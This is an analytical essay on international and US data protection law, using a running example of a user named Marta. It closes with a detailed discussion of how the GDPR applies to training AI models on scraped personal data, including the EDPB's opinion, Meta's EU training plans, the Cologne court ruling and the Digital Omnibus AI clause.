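The United Kingdom kept the GDPR as domestic law after leaving the EU and has changed it gradually. BSA, a software industry group, says the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 takes a "more flexible approach" to certain automated decisions (BSA, 2026).

If Marta applied to a British bank for her €5,000 loan, the bank would no longer need one of the exceptions in Article 22 to let software refuse her. It would have to tell her about the decision and let her comment, ask for human intervention and contest the result. The old restriction survives mainly for decisions that use special category data. For other decisions, it is up to Marta to object afterwards. The change is worse for people who don't realise that software refused them, or who lack the time to complain, than for people with a lawyer.

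The Act also adds "recognised legitimate interests", including preventing crime and protecting vulnerable people. A company relying on one of these must still show that the processing is necessary, but it doesn't have to weigh the interest against people's rights, because Parliament has already done so. A company answering an access request need only make a reasonable and proportionate search.

The European Commission renewed Britain's adequacy status in 2025, after the Act passed. This suggests that a country can loosen the GDPR's rules to some extent and still keep that status. The renewal also weakens the argument that the EU must keep every detail of Article 22, which the Commission proposed to relax that November.

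### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's law dates from 2011, before the GDPR, and is stricter in places. A company must prove that it collected only the minimum data it needed, and it may not refuse to serve customers because they decline to provide more. The GDPR reaches similar results through accountability and the rules on freely given consent, but the Korean text is plainer. A later amendment gave people a right to refuse fully automated decisions that significantly affect them, or to get an explanation.

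An adequacy decision can create two levels of protection within one country. Before the Commission recognised Japan's protection as adequate in 2019, the Japanese authority adopted extra rules for data arriving from the EU. These rules required companies to treat information about someone's sexual orientation or trade union membership as sensitive, which Japanese law did not require for other data.

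Japan has also promoted a looser international approach called "Data Free Flow with Trust", which is meant to connect different privacy systems without making them the same. When Privacy Laws & Business asked McGrath in May 2026 whether it was still live, he said it was "certainly not a live issue on my desk". The EU seems content with its own list of countries whose data protection it considers adequate.

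### Kenya and Chile

Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 follows the GDPR closely, including its principles, individual rights and limits on automated decisions, but its penalties are much smaller. The maximum is 5 million shillings (roughly €33,000) or 1% of annual turnover, whichever is lower, which is negligible for a multinational company. The GDPR uses the higher of its two amounts.

Kenyan courts can also order companies to delete data. In May 2025 the High Court ordered the company behind Worldcoin to delete the biometric data it had collected in Kenya. The company had offered people cryptocurrency in return for scans of their irises. The court found that the company had not properly assessed the risks and that the payment had undermined people's consent. Losing the data probably hurt the company more than a fine of €33,000 would have.

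Chile has had a data protection law since 1999, but it had no specialised authority to enforce it, so people generally had to go to court. A reform published in December 2024 rewrites the law along European lines and creates an agency that can issue fines. The reform was due to take full effect on 1 December 2026. Fines can reach 4% of annual revenue, as in the EU, for the most serious repeated violations by larger companies. Chileans already had some of the rights in the reform, so the agency may matter more than the new wording.

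### Borrowed laws and local capacity

Critics of this copying argue that governments can adopt a European text much faster than they can build the institutions to enforce it. Cambodia's draft law of July 2025 still did not provide for a data protection authority and left much of its content to later regulations. Greenleaf thought the law might be better than nothing, but perhaps not if it went unenforced. Simpson mentions Indonesia and Ecuador among the countries that only recently introduced agencies to enforce their existing privacy laws.

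The complaint figures also suggest a gap. Since July 2024, Brazil's ANPD has received about 400 complaints a month from a population of more than 200 million. Ireland's DPC received new cases at over three times that rate in 2025, in a country of about five million. The comparison is rough, because the DPC counts more than formal complaints and handles cases from other countries. Even so, most Brazilians with a grievance about their data probably never take it to the ANPD. The DPC has far more money per person, but still takes years over its largest cases. Greenleaf is pessimistic about rich countries too, and in *The global trajectory of 50 years of data privacy laws* describes an impasse between these laws and the business of "surveillance capitalism".

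A related criticism is that the copied laws carry European priorities abroad. They are written as if everyone has their own phone and can read a privacy notice, which may not be true in a village where a family shares a phone. India's Act partly addresses this by letting people read notices in any of 22 Indian languages, though that does not help someone who cannot read. Compliance may also cost small local companies more, relative to their size, than it costs Google or Meta, which built their systems for Europe years ago. Evidence that the GDPR raised cloud costs most for the smallest European firms gives this worry some support. Japan's special rules for European data are perhaps the clearest case of a country adjusting its protection to suit foreigners.

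Defenders reply that the principles are not especially European. The German state of Hesse passed the first data privacy law in 1970, but the American code of fair information practices followed in 1973, and the United States and Japan supported the OECD's 1980 guidelines. On this view, Kenya and Brazil have joined an international tradition that the EU developed further, and their people have as much reason as Europeans to want to know who holds their data.

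The reply works well for purpose limitation, minimisation and transparency, but less well for adequacy tests and turnover-based fines, which countries took from the EU's more recent practice. These tests and fines also demand the most from an authority. A country could keep the old principles and apply them through simpler rules, such as Korea's ban on refusing service to people who withhold unnecessary data.

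Courts can also ground borrowed data protection rules in their national constitutions. In 2026, Argentina's Supreme Court treated consent as a constitutional requirement, according to Privacy Laws & Business. It based this on Argentina's data protection law, which draws on European models, rather than on Convention 108, a treaty to which Argentina is a party. Argentines who object to a company's use of their data can now rely on their constitution, even if the EU changes the GDPR.

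## Privacy laws in the American states

The United States has no national law like the GDPR, so most of its general privacy rules for companies come from the states. These rules generally let a company collect and use personal data unless a particular provision forbids it, whereas the GDPR requires a legal basis before a company processes any personal data. Federal privacy laws cover separate fields such as banking, medical records and video rental. Elsewhere, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but for many years a company was fairly safe if it did what its privacy notice described.

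California passed the first broad state privacy law in 2018. *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation* (Jones, 2026), a release from a technology trade association, counts 23 states with such laws in November 2026. Codamail's *US State Privacy Laws* explains that some counts are one higher because they include Florida, whose law applies mainly to companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. Four of the 23 states passed their laws this year. According to Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026), these take effect on 1 January 2027 in Louisiana and Oklahoma, in May 2027 in Alabama and in January 2028 in Vermont.

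### European rights, American defaults

The states took much of their vocabulary from Europe. The Maryland General Assembly's *Maryland Online Data Privacy Act of 2024* (2024), for example, defines controllers, processors and consent almost exactly as the GDPR does. People can generally ask a company to show, correct or delete their data, and can take a copy elsewhere. Of the 22 state privacy laws passed by June 2026, 19 also required a written assessment before risky processing, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Testimony of Caitriona Fitzgerald*, given to a congressional subcommittee on behalf of the advocacy group EPIC.

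The states did not copy the GDPR's list of legal bases. If Marta moves to Texas and keeps using the shoe app, the company can track her for advertising and sell her data until she tells it to stop. She can also opt out of profiling used in important decisions about her, such as whether she gets a loan. The company needs her consent only for sensitive data and for uses incompatible with the purposes it disclosed.

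Opting out of hundreds of sites one by one is impractical, so twelve states require companies to honour a browser setting that automatically sends the refusal to every site. Marta then has to opt out only once, but she has to know that the setting exists, and most people keep the default they are given.

The state laws also cover less than the GDPR. Solove (2026) explains in *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* that most exempt small businesses and all exempt data that certain federal laws already cover. Maryland's law, like most, does not protect people as employees. It also does not cover information that a company reasonably believes someone has lawfully made public, so a firm that copies public web pages owes far less to the people on them than it would under the GDPR.

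### Two rules with the same name

*Data Minimization's Substantive Turn* (Francis, 2025), a paper for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, distinguishes "procedural" from "substantive" minimisation. Under the procedural rule, a company must limit collection to what is "adequate, relevant and reasonably necessary" for the purposes it has disclosed. Fourteen of the 19 state laws passed by 2024 had this rule. Utah, Iowa and Rhode Island had no explicit minimisation rule.

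The wording is close to the GDPR's, which also measures necessity against a purpose the company chooses. But in Europe the purpose must be specific and legitimate, and the company needs a legal basis for it. Without those conditions, a company can allow itself to collect more data by listing more purposes.

Under Maryland's substantive rule, a company may collect only the data it reasonably needs to supply the product or service a customer has requested, and the amount must be proportionate to that purpose. It may collect, process or share sensitive data only if "strictly necessary" for that product or service, and it may not sell such data, according to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack. Sensitive data include health data and any location accurate to within 1,750 feet (about 530 metres).

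To compare the rules, suppose the shoe app's privacy notice lists delivery, product development, advertising and "sharing with partners" as its purposes:

| What the app does | Texas: disclosed purposes | Maryland: requested product |
|---|---|---|
| Collects Marta's address to deliver shoes | Allowed | Allowed |
| Collects her date of birth to study which age groups buy which shoes | Allowed, since the notice mentions product development | Not allowed, because she can get her shoes without it |
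| Uses her precise location when she looks for the nearest branch | Allowed with her consent | Allowed, because the search cannot work without it |
| Records her precise location all day and sells it | Allowed with her consent | Not allowed, even with her consent |

For ordinary data, however, Maryland's rule restricts only collection, and a separate clause lets the company reuse what it has for any purpose compatible with those in its notice. The app could not ask for Marta's date of birth for market research, but it could probably use the orders it already holds for that purpose. For sensitive data, the strict rule covers every kind of processing, including reuse.

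### Why most states kept the weaker rule

Connecticut's attorney general called the state's procedural rule an "exploitable standard" because it lets businesses collect data they do not need as long as they mention the collection in a long and confusing notice. Fitzgerald said every football league her eight-year-old joins makes her download a new app to see the schedule, and he cannot play unless she accepts the terms, whatever they are.

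In *Letter of Concern*, the law professor Woodrow Hartzog (2026) told Vermont's legislators that a company could justify even selling people's locations to stalkers by putting that purpose in its terms. That overstates what the rule permits, because most of these laws also require consent for location data and other laws punish helping a stalker. But Hartzog expected consent requirements to produce little more than extra "I agree" buttons, and Europe's experience with cookie banners supports him.

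Francis also sets out the case for the procedural rule. One law has to cover very different businesses, and a disclosure rule makes it fairly clear to each of them what to do. Critics of Maryland's approach fear that it will block beneficial uses that nobody asked for, such as research, product improvement and training AI models. Maryland's approach also takes some choices away from customers. Marta, for example, could not sell her location data through the app even if she wanted to.

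How strict Maryland's rule will be depends on how "necessary" is interpreted. In *Data Privacy in Maryland*, the state's Attorney General tells businesses that they can judge necessity by what a reasonable consumer would expect. That test is more flexible than asking whether the product could work without the data, and a company could argue that customers now expect recommendations based on their clicks.

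There has been little time to test such arguments. The law took effect on 1 October 2025 but does not apply to processing before 1 April 2026 (Burstein and Del Priore, 2025, *Three Compliance Curve Balls to Watch Under Maryland's Comprehensive Privacy Law (MODPA)*). Until April 2027, the attorney general must consider giving companies 60 days to fix a violation. Penalties are up to $10,000 per violation, or $25,000 for repeated ones.

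Other states have been reluctant to adopt Maryland's rule. Connecticut, Colorado and Oregon all considered and rejected it in 2025, according to Kim's *The Connecticut Data Privacy Act Gets an Overhaul (Again)*. Vermont's legislature passed a version in 2024, but the governor vetoed the bill (FPF's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts*). The law he signed in June 2026 closely follows Connecticut's, as business groups had wanted (Snell & Wilmer's *Vermont Data Privacy and Online Surveillance Act*, 2026).

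States have been more willing to ban the sale of particular kinds of data. In 2026, Connecticut and Virginia joined Maryland and Oregon in banning the sale of precise location data (Morgan Lewis, *US State Consumer Privacy Law Update*, 2026). From January 2027, Delaware will require stronger minimisation for sensitive data (*State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again*, 2026). A ban on selling location data is narrower than Maryland's general rule, but violations are much easier to identify.

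### California and the customer's expectations

California has a third approach. In November 2020, voters approved a ballot measure that added a purpose and proportionality rule to the state's privacy law, effective January 2023. A business may collect, use, retain and share personal data only in ways that are reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose of collection, or to another disclosed purpose compatible with the context in which it collected the data.

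Regulations from March 2023 explain how to apply this. The purpose must match what the customer reasonably expects, which depends on her relationship with the business, the kind and amount of data, how the business obtained them, how clearly it described the purpose, and how obvious the involvement of other companies was. A notice therefore helps to show what people expected, but a sentence buried deep in a long notice is not conclusive. The business must then consider the minimum data it needs, the possible harm to people and any safeguards. A use that fails the test requires consent.

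California's regulations give the example of an online shop, which may need the customer's order, payment and shipping details, and an email address to confirm the purchase. Marta's shoe app could collect the same information there. It could not record her location all day without her consent, because customers don't expect that from a shoe shop. In Maryland, the company would not have the option of asking for her consent.

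Kim traces California's factors for judging the reuse of personal data to the compatibility test in Article 6(4) of the GDPR. Colorado adopted similar factors, and Connecticut followed both states with a list that took effect in July 2026. Connecticut then amended its purpose rule again, effective October, according to Inside Privacy's *State Comprehensive Privacy Law Round-Up*.

### California's rules on automated decisions

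The California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's privacy law alongside the attorney general, has also written regulations on automated decision-making technology. They took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses already using the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the duties specific to it.

The rules apply when software replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgment in a significant decision about lending, housing, education, employment or health care. For example, a warehouse company might use software to score job applicants and reject the lowest-scoring half without reading their applications. The company must tell applicants about the software before using it and, if they ask, explain how the software reached their result. It must also let them opt out, unless they can appeal to a person with the power to overturn the decision. Employers also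 don't have to offer an opt-out if their hiring software assesses only a candidate's ability to do the job, works as intended and does not discriminate unlawfully.

The company can avoid these duties by involving a human reviewer who knows how to interpret the score, considers it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the outcome. This is close to the European standard for meaningful human review. The main difference is that California permits such decisions by default, while Article 22 of the GDPR forbids them unless an exception applies.

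The agency's formal draft of November 2024 went much further. It also covered software that substantially helped a person to decide, and would have given people rights over profiling for behavioural advertising, monitoring at work and in public places, and the use of their data to train certain systems. Businesses objected to the cost, and Governor Gavin Newsom urged restraint. In May 2025 the agency's board cut these parts from the rules on automated decisions and removed insurance, among other areas, from the list of significant decisions. It adopted the final text in July, and the state office that reviews regulations approved it in September. Some of the practices cut from those rules, including certain kinds of workplace monitoring and AI training, still require a risk assessment.

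Connecticut's law is broader in that, since July 2026, it has let people opt out of profiling behind any automated decision with serious effects, even if a human was involved. According to Kim, they can also question the result, learn the reason for it and review the data, but only "if feasible". They can have a decision based on wrong data reconsidered only in housing cases. Minnesota, which introduced a similar right first, has no feasibility condition and also requires companies to tell people what they could have done to get a different result.

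### Honda, Healthline and later cases

In March 2025 the California agency fined the carmaker Honda $632,500. Honda had required people who wanted to stop the sale of their data to give their name, address, email address and phone number, although it generally needed only two pieces of information to find a customer. Its cookie tool let people accept tracking in one step but required two steps to refuse it. Honda also could not produce contracts with the advertising companies that received the data.

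The first part of the case applied minimisation to the opt-out process. The agency had warned about this in April 2024 in its first enforcement advisory, which JD Supra described as a possible turn towards enforcement. The fine was small for Honda, but other companies can easily apply the rule, since they only have to count the boxes on their forms.

The Healthline case tested the purpose rule more directly. Healthline publishes medical articles online and earns money from advertising. California's attorney general alleged that it kept sharing readers' data with advertisers after they had opted out. The data included article titles suggesting that a reader had just been diagnosed with an illness such as HIV or multiple sclerosis. He argued that the sharing would have broken the purpose rule even if no reader had opted out, because people looking up an illness would not expect it. In July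 2025 Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million and to stop sharing titles that reveal a diagnosis.

The Healthline case was the first time California had enforced its purpose limitation rule, and the same reasoning could apply to many other sites that pass page titles to advertisers. But Healthline settled, so no judge had to decide what readers expect.

Later cases have mostly concerned opt-outs and notices, probably because it is much easier to show that an opt-out button fails than that a company has more data than it needs. In September 2025 the agency fined the farm-supply chain Tractor Supply $1.35 million, partly because it had not told job applicants about their privacy rights. California's law is unusual in giving applicants these rights. In February 2026 Disney agreed to pay the state $2.75 million over opt-outs that did not work across all the devices and streaming services linked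 to a customer's account.

Texas sued the insurer Allstate in January 2025, accusing it of secretly collecting drivers' location data through phone apps and selling the data. People generally cannot bring such cases themselves, because most state privacy laws leave enforcement to the attorney general. California's law lets people sue, but only over certain data breaches.

### A national law that would override the states

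Congress came closest to passing a general privacy law in 2022, when a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. The full House never voted on the bill, which contained the minimisation language that Maryland later adapted. A bipartisan successor failed in 2024. In *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026), a lawyer explains that lawmakers from California and other states opposed losing their own laws.

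House Republicans introduced the latest proposed federal privacy law, the SECURE Data Act, on 22 April 2026. It would give people rights to access, correct and delete their data and to opt out of sales and targeted advertising. Its minimisation rule is procedural and tied to the purposes a company discloses (Consumer Finance Monitor, *U.S. House Committee Releases SECURE Data Act*, 2026). It would override any state law that "relates to" its provisions, and only the FTC and state attorneys general could enforce it (Zweifel-Keegan and Botero, in *SECURE Data Act*).

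Supporters argue that differing state rules raise costs for companies and leave people in other states unprotected. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) reports that the committee's chair presented the bill at a June hearing as an alternative to European regulation. Two Republicans were less comfortable with its approach to consent. One wanted companies to ask before sharing people's data, and the other admitted that he scrolls through privacy policies and clicks "yes".

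Fitzgerald told the same hearing that the bill would be worse than no federal law. It would end Maryland's ban on selling sensitive data, whereas earlier federal privacy laws generally let states set stricter rules. It would also give companies 45 days to fix any violation before an authority could act. Even if Allstate did everything Texas alleges, it could escape a penalty by stopping within that time.

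Her claim that the bill is weaker than the weakest state law goes too far, at least on minimisation, because some states have no explicit minimisation rule. The bill would also give new rights to people in the 27 states without a general privacy law. Solove's finding that the state laws have more similarities than differences weakens the industry's complaint about a patchwork. A federal minimum that lets states go further could meet both objections, but companies would still have to follow Maryland's stricter rule in Maryland.

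In September, a privacy specialist told Quinlan that the chance of Congress passing a general privacy law before the end of 2026 was "vanishingly small". If Congress does not pass the SECURE Data Act before the current session ends in January 2027, the bill will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

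## Training AI models on personal data

Suppose that in 2019 Marta wrote on a public running forum, under her own name, that her asthma had nearly stopped her finishing a marathon. Seven years later, a company copies the page to train a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Under India's Act or Maryland's law, the company would owe her little or nothing, because she published the post herself. The GDPR has no such exemption. The company becomes a controller of her data when it copies the page, so Article 5 applies from then on, even before anyone uses the chatbot.

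Developers get much of their training text by scraping, which means copying web pages automatically. Some add data they already hold, such as their users' posts. They remove duplicates and junk, then train the model on the rest. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and software adjusts billions of the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors.

In September 2024 the DPC asked the EDPB how the GDPR applies to training AI models on personal data, because the national authorities had no common position. The EDPB answered that December in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*.

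### Purpose, legal basis, quantity and notice

The developer has to start by stating a purpose. The Article 29 Working Party usually considered "future research" too vague, and "training AI" is about as vague. But the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list all its uses, because customers will discover many of them later. The EDPB therefore asks for what the developer already knows, such as the type of model, what it should be able to do, and whether the developer plans to sell it or keep it for internal use. Collecting the text, training the model and running the chatbot may be separate processing activities, each with its own purpose and controller.

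This is a fairly lenient standard, but a much stricter one might rule out general-purpose models. A social network that wants to train on old posts must also show that training is compatible with the purpose it originally collected them for. The EDPB left this compatibility test out of its opinion.

Developers also need a legal basis for training on personal data. They can hardly ask for consent when they do not know whose data they have copied, and they have no contract with most people on the web. Private developers therefore usually rely on legitimate interests. The EDPB confirmed that they can, provided they pass the usual tests of interest, necessity and balancing.

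To pass the necessity test, the developer must consider whether it could achieve its purpose with less personal data or none. The EDPB compares the plan with less intrusive alternatives that would work "just as effectively". In a footnote, however, it quotes an Advocate General's view from 2008 that an alternative only has to perform adequately. Models tend to improve with more text, so a developer can justify almost any amount of data if the alternative has to be just as good. If adequate performance is enough, the developer has to explain why a slightly worse model would not do. The researchers on data minimisation had to choose this tolerance, ε, for themselves, and the EDPB does not set it either.

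It also makes more sense to ask whether kinds of data are necessary than to ask about a single post like Marta's. Nobody could measure the effect of removing one post from a trillion words, but the same is true of every other post, and removing them all would leave no model. A developer can train a chatbot to write as people do without using anyone's real phone number, and the EDPB suggests replacing names and email addresses with invented ones where the real ones do not matter. But the developer has to keep some real names if the chatbot is to answer questions such as who the prime minister is.

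The developer must also tell people how it uses their data. Under Article 14 it should inform Marta within a month, but looking for her address would mean collecting more data about her. Developers therefore turn to the exception for cases where informing people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB warns that they can use this exception only if they fully meet its conditions.

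Since August 2025, the AI Act, a separate EU law, has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, including the main websites they scraped. Marta might find the running forum in that summary if it is large enough, but she would not learn whether the company kept her post.

### How the EDPB weighs the interests

The EDPB's examples of interests that may be legitimate include developing a chatbot to assist users, detecting fraud and improving the detection of security threats. The interest has to be lawful, precisely stated and real, and most commercial developers can meet these conditions. Balancing is harder because the developer has to weigh its interest against the interests of people it cannot identify.

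The EDPB also considers the interests of the people whose data is used, including their wish to keep control of it. People who know that companies scrape data indiscriminately may feel watched and stop writing openly, which affects freedom of expression. The impact is more serious when the developer uses a large amount of data, when the data is sensitive, or when it concerns many people or children. The developer also has to consider how others could misuse the model, for example to produce deepfakes or phishing messages. Benefits count too, such as better access to health care or education.

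Much depends on what people could reasonably expect when they shared their data. Marta chose a public forum, which helps the developer's case, but she was talking to other runners and has no relationship with the company. In 2019 few people on such a forum would have expected anyone to train a chatbot on their posts. The site's privacy settings also matter, as does whether people know that information about them is online, since a friend may have posted Marta's race photo without telling her.

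According to the EDPB, a developer cannot create the necessary expectation just by mentioning AI training in its privacy policy. The EDPB also cites *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, in which the Court of Justice doubted that "product improvement" could outweigh users' interests, given the scale of Meta's processing and its effect on them. That case concerned data about individuals' behaviour on and off Facebook, so it does not settle the question for a model that learns general patterns from text.

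If the balance seems to favour the people concerned, the developer can add safeguards, such as respecting a site's robots.txt file, which lists the pages that automated visitors should avoid. The table applies some of the EDPB's suggestions to Marta's post.

| Stage | Safeguard | Effect for Marta |
|---|---|---|
| Before scraping | Skip sites that object to scraping, and sources likely to contain sensitive or dangerous details | The forum can keep her post out of the dataset |
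| Before scraping | Offer a list where people can opt out in advance | She can exclude her posts if she knows about the list |
| Before training | Wait for a reasonable time after collecting the data | She has time to object before the model learns from her post |
| Before training | Replace names with invented ones | The model sees the story under another name |
| Before or after training | Delete data on request, even where the law does not require it | She does not have to prove that she has a right to deletion |
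| After release | Filter the chatbot's answers and let people report personal data in them | The company can block an answer that mentions her asthma |

These measures count as extra safeguards only if the GDPR does not already require them. A developer that deletes phone numbers it never needed is complying with data minimisation, so the deletion does not count in its favour in the balancing test. The EDPB also encourages developers to publish the balancing test so that outsiders can check it.

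A developer that trains a model unlawfully may have to pay a fine, delete part of its dataset or retrain the model. An authority can order the developer to delete the model if nothing milder would work and deletion is proportionate. A company that uses somebody else's model should check where the training data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. How far unlawful training affects the later use of a model depends partly on whether the model still contains personal data.

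*EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* reports that organisations appreciated the confirmation about legitimate interests but had hoped for more practical solutions. The complaint is fair, because the EDPB lists many factors and leaves each authority to weigh them, so two authorities could follow the opinion faithfully and reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The first big test was Meta, whose plans had prompted the debate.

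### Meta pauses and restarts

In spring 2024 Meta told its European users that from 26 June it would train AI models on public content from Facebook and Instagram. It would rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis, and users could object by filling in a form. noyb complained to authorities in 11 countries, arguing among other things that Meta made it needlessly hard to object. On 14 June, after talks with the DPC, Meta agreed to pause the plan across the EU.

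The DPC then asked the EDPB for its opinion, and Meta revised its plan. In April 2025 Meta announced that it would use adults' public posts and comments, and people's conversations with its Meta AI assistant. It would not use private messages with friends and family, or the public posts of users under 18.

In a statement on 21 May 2025, the DPC listed the changes Meta had made in response to its recommendations. Meta had written clearer notices, given people more time before training began and made the objection form easier to use. It had also added measures to remove identifying details, filter the training data and screen the model's output, and had updated its assessments of the risks and of its legitimate interest. The DPC did not formally approve the training. It asked Meta to report in October 2025 on how well the measures were working.

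Meta's plan was better for users than most scraping in two respects. Meta could notify its users through its apps and by email, which a company scraping the open web usually cannot do. It also said it would honour every objection, including those it had received in 2024, whereas Article 21 normally requires people to give grounds relating to their own situation. But Meta could not notify everybody whose data appeared in those posts. If Marta has no Facebook account but her sister posts publicly about Marta's asthma, Marta gets no notification.

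Training began on 27 May 2025, after a last attempt to stop it had failed in a German court.

### The Cologne ruling and its critics

The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia applied to the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent injunction, which the court refused on 23 May 2025 (case 15 UKl 2/25). The court made only a preliminary assessment, as courts do in urgent proceedings, and found no violation of the GDPR or the Digital Markets Act.

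The judges applied the same tests as the EDPB and cited its opinion. They accepted that developing AI was a legitimate interest. On necessity, they found that Meta had no equally effective but less intrusive way to achieve its aim, because training needs large amounts of data and Meta could not practically anonymise all of it. Counting only equally effective alternatives is the more generous to developers of the two standards in the EDPB's opinion.

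In the balancing test, the court acknowledged that the training would affect many people, including children and others whom users mention in their posts. It still decided in favour of Meta, partly because the posts were already public and search engines could find them. Meta had announced its plans in 2024 and informed users again in 2025. Users could keep their posts out of the training by objecting or by making them private. Meta had also taken steps to remove details such as names and email addresses. The court also noted that the DPC, as lead authority, was not taking action against the plan.

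The claim under the Digital Markets Act concerned its ban on combining personal data from different services without consent. The court held that Meta would not be combining data in this sense, because it did not plan to link a person's Facebook data with their Instagram data. The court admitted that it had little case law to rely on.

Critics object most strongly to the burden the ruling places on users. Before Meta restarted training, noyb had argued that the company should ask for consent and would get enough data even if only a minority agreed. If that is true, training on everyone else's posts fails the necessity test. The Cologne judges had no evidence of how much worse a model trained only on consenting users' posts would be, and outsiders could hardly produce any. The consumer association also thought Meta had given people too little time to object. An objection made after training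 can stop further use of someone's posts, but it does not easily change a model already trained on them.

The court's argument about public posts is also open to doubt. A search engine helps people find a post, as its author might have wanted, while a model is trained on the post for purposes the author never considered. Someone who wrote on Facebook in 2012 could not have expected that use, and a notice in 2025 cannot change what they expected then. However, the training does not single anyone out, whereas Meta's advertising does. Training is therefore much easier to defend than a personal advertising profile under the Article 29 Working Party's distinction between looking for trends and targeting individuals.

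The association could not appeal, so no higher court reviewed the reasoning. Hamburg's data protection commissioner dropped his own urgent procedure a few days later in favour of a common European approach. In August 2025 a court in Schleswig rejected a similar application from a Dutch foundation, but only because the matter was no longer urgent. The Cologne ruling is useful to developers, but other courts are free to disagree with it.

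### Sensitive data that nobody wanted

The court had most difficulty with special category data. Marta's asthma is health data, which Article 9 protects even if the developer is only interested in how people write about sport. Article 9 bans processing such data unless an exception applies, and legitimate interests are not one of the exceptions. After *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, a single item of special category data can bring a whole mixed dataset under the ban. Any large scrape of the web will contain some, so a strict reading would make most training on scraped text unlawful.

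One exception covers data that a person has "manifestly made public". It may apply to Marta's own post, because she chose to write on an open forum under her own name, but it does not apply to her sister's post about her. Explicit consent would solve the problem, but the developer would need it from everyone whose illness, religion or politics is mentioned in the text.

In 2019 the Court of Justice held that the ban on processing sensitive data applies to a search engine only within its responsibilities and capabilities, and in practice only after someone asks it to remove a link. The Cologne court applied similar reasoning to people mentioned in other people's posts, so that the ban would take effect only when they asked Meta to remove their data.

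This avoids an unworkable result, but the comparison with search engines is weak. A search engine has no influence over the pages it links to and can remove a link within minutes, whereas Meta chooses its training data, and a request that comes too late may have little effect on the model. People can also find links they dislike by searching for their own names, but Marta has no comparable way to search a training set. The court did not refer the question to the Court of Justice, and the EDPB had excluded special category data from its opinion. The EU's legislators are now trying to settle the question.

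### The AI clause in the Digital Omnibus

The Commission published the Digital Omnibus, its package of amendments to several digital laws, on 19 November 2025. Parliament and the Council, which represents member state governments, must each adopt a position before they negotiate a final text. A separate part on the AI Act is already in force, so the remaining dispute concerns data protection, cookies and related rules.

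The Commission proposed a new Article 88c for the GDPR to confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interests when they develop or operate AI. Taylor Wessing (2025) considered this one of the package's most notable points. Under the clause, a person's interests could still override the company's. It also called for safeguards, including an unconditional right to object, which people could use without giving a reason.

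The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor issued a joint opinion on the proposal in February 2026. According to Agence Europe (2026), they favoured the AI clause if it came with safeguards.

The member states were more hostile at first. Their draft of 15 April 2026 explicitly opposed Article 88c, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. The May draft also dropped the clause, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). But the preamble of that draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), kept part of the idea. Under a new recital, AI development "may be regarded" as a legitimate interest where appropriate, unless people's own interests override it or another law requires consent. A recital can guide a court but does not bind it as an article does.

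The governments had planned to agree their position at the end of June. *Digital Omnibus*, an update from the Czech industry association AAVIT, says they postponed the agreement after Germany and seven other states asked for more time. Ireland then took over the Council's rotating presidency and brought the clause back as Article 88bis. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by European teachers' unions about a leaked September text, urged governments to reject it because technology companies could use students' and teachers' data to train AI.

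The member states' ambassadors reached an agreement on 21 October, after failing to do so on 7 October (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Under the agreed Article 88bis, a company may rely on a legitimate interest to process personal data when developing or operating an AI system or model. According to Cornelißen (2026, *Daten-Omnibus*), the text also requires safeguards and applies the Article 21 right to object to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis.

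### Does the clause make AI processing lawful?

noyb, in *AI* (2026), called the result a "digital expropriation". On its reading, the Council's text assumes that a company's interest in AI outweighs people's rights. Companies could then use almost any data they had ever collected, including decades-old chats and data about people who were never their customers. noyb also regards the safeguards as empty, because Article 21 and the general duty to take protective measures in Article 24 would apply anyway.

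Others read the clause more narrowly. Cornelißen points out that the balancing test remains, because it is part of the legal basis that Article 88bis refers to. The law firm Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus* similarly notes that under the Commission's version, a developer would still have to be transparent, assess necessity and minimise its data.

The narrower reading seems better, because legislators could have created a seventh legal basis with no balancing test if they had wanted to make all AI processing lawful. Under that reading, Marta could still argue that her interests outweigh the company's, and the company would still have to prove its case under the accountability principle.

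But noyb reasonably warns that once the law names AI as a legitimate interest, a court may give that interest more weight, and it will be harder to argue that a particular AI product should not get that weight. The clause covers operating AI as well as training it. If the shoe company replaced an ordinary program for analysing customers with an AI model that did the same job, it could cite a special provision in its favour, even though its customers would be no better protected.

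noyb is also right that the Council weakened the safeguards in one respect. The right to object in Article 21 has conditions, whereas the Commission had proposed one without them, which is close to what Meta offered voluntarily in 2025. Extending Article 21 to every legal basis is worth something in return, but not to people whose data a developer scrapes, because they have this right already.

*Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a report by the Brussels think tank CERRE, supports the Commission's clause because it would remove the legal uncertainty that Draghi complained about in 2025 and that has held back European developers. But it is hard to say how much of that uncertainty the clause would remove. The EDPB had already confirmed the legal basis in 2024, and most of the remaining doubt concerns necessity and balancing, which developers would still have to assess case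 by case.

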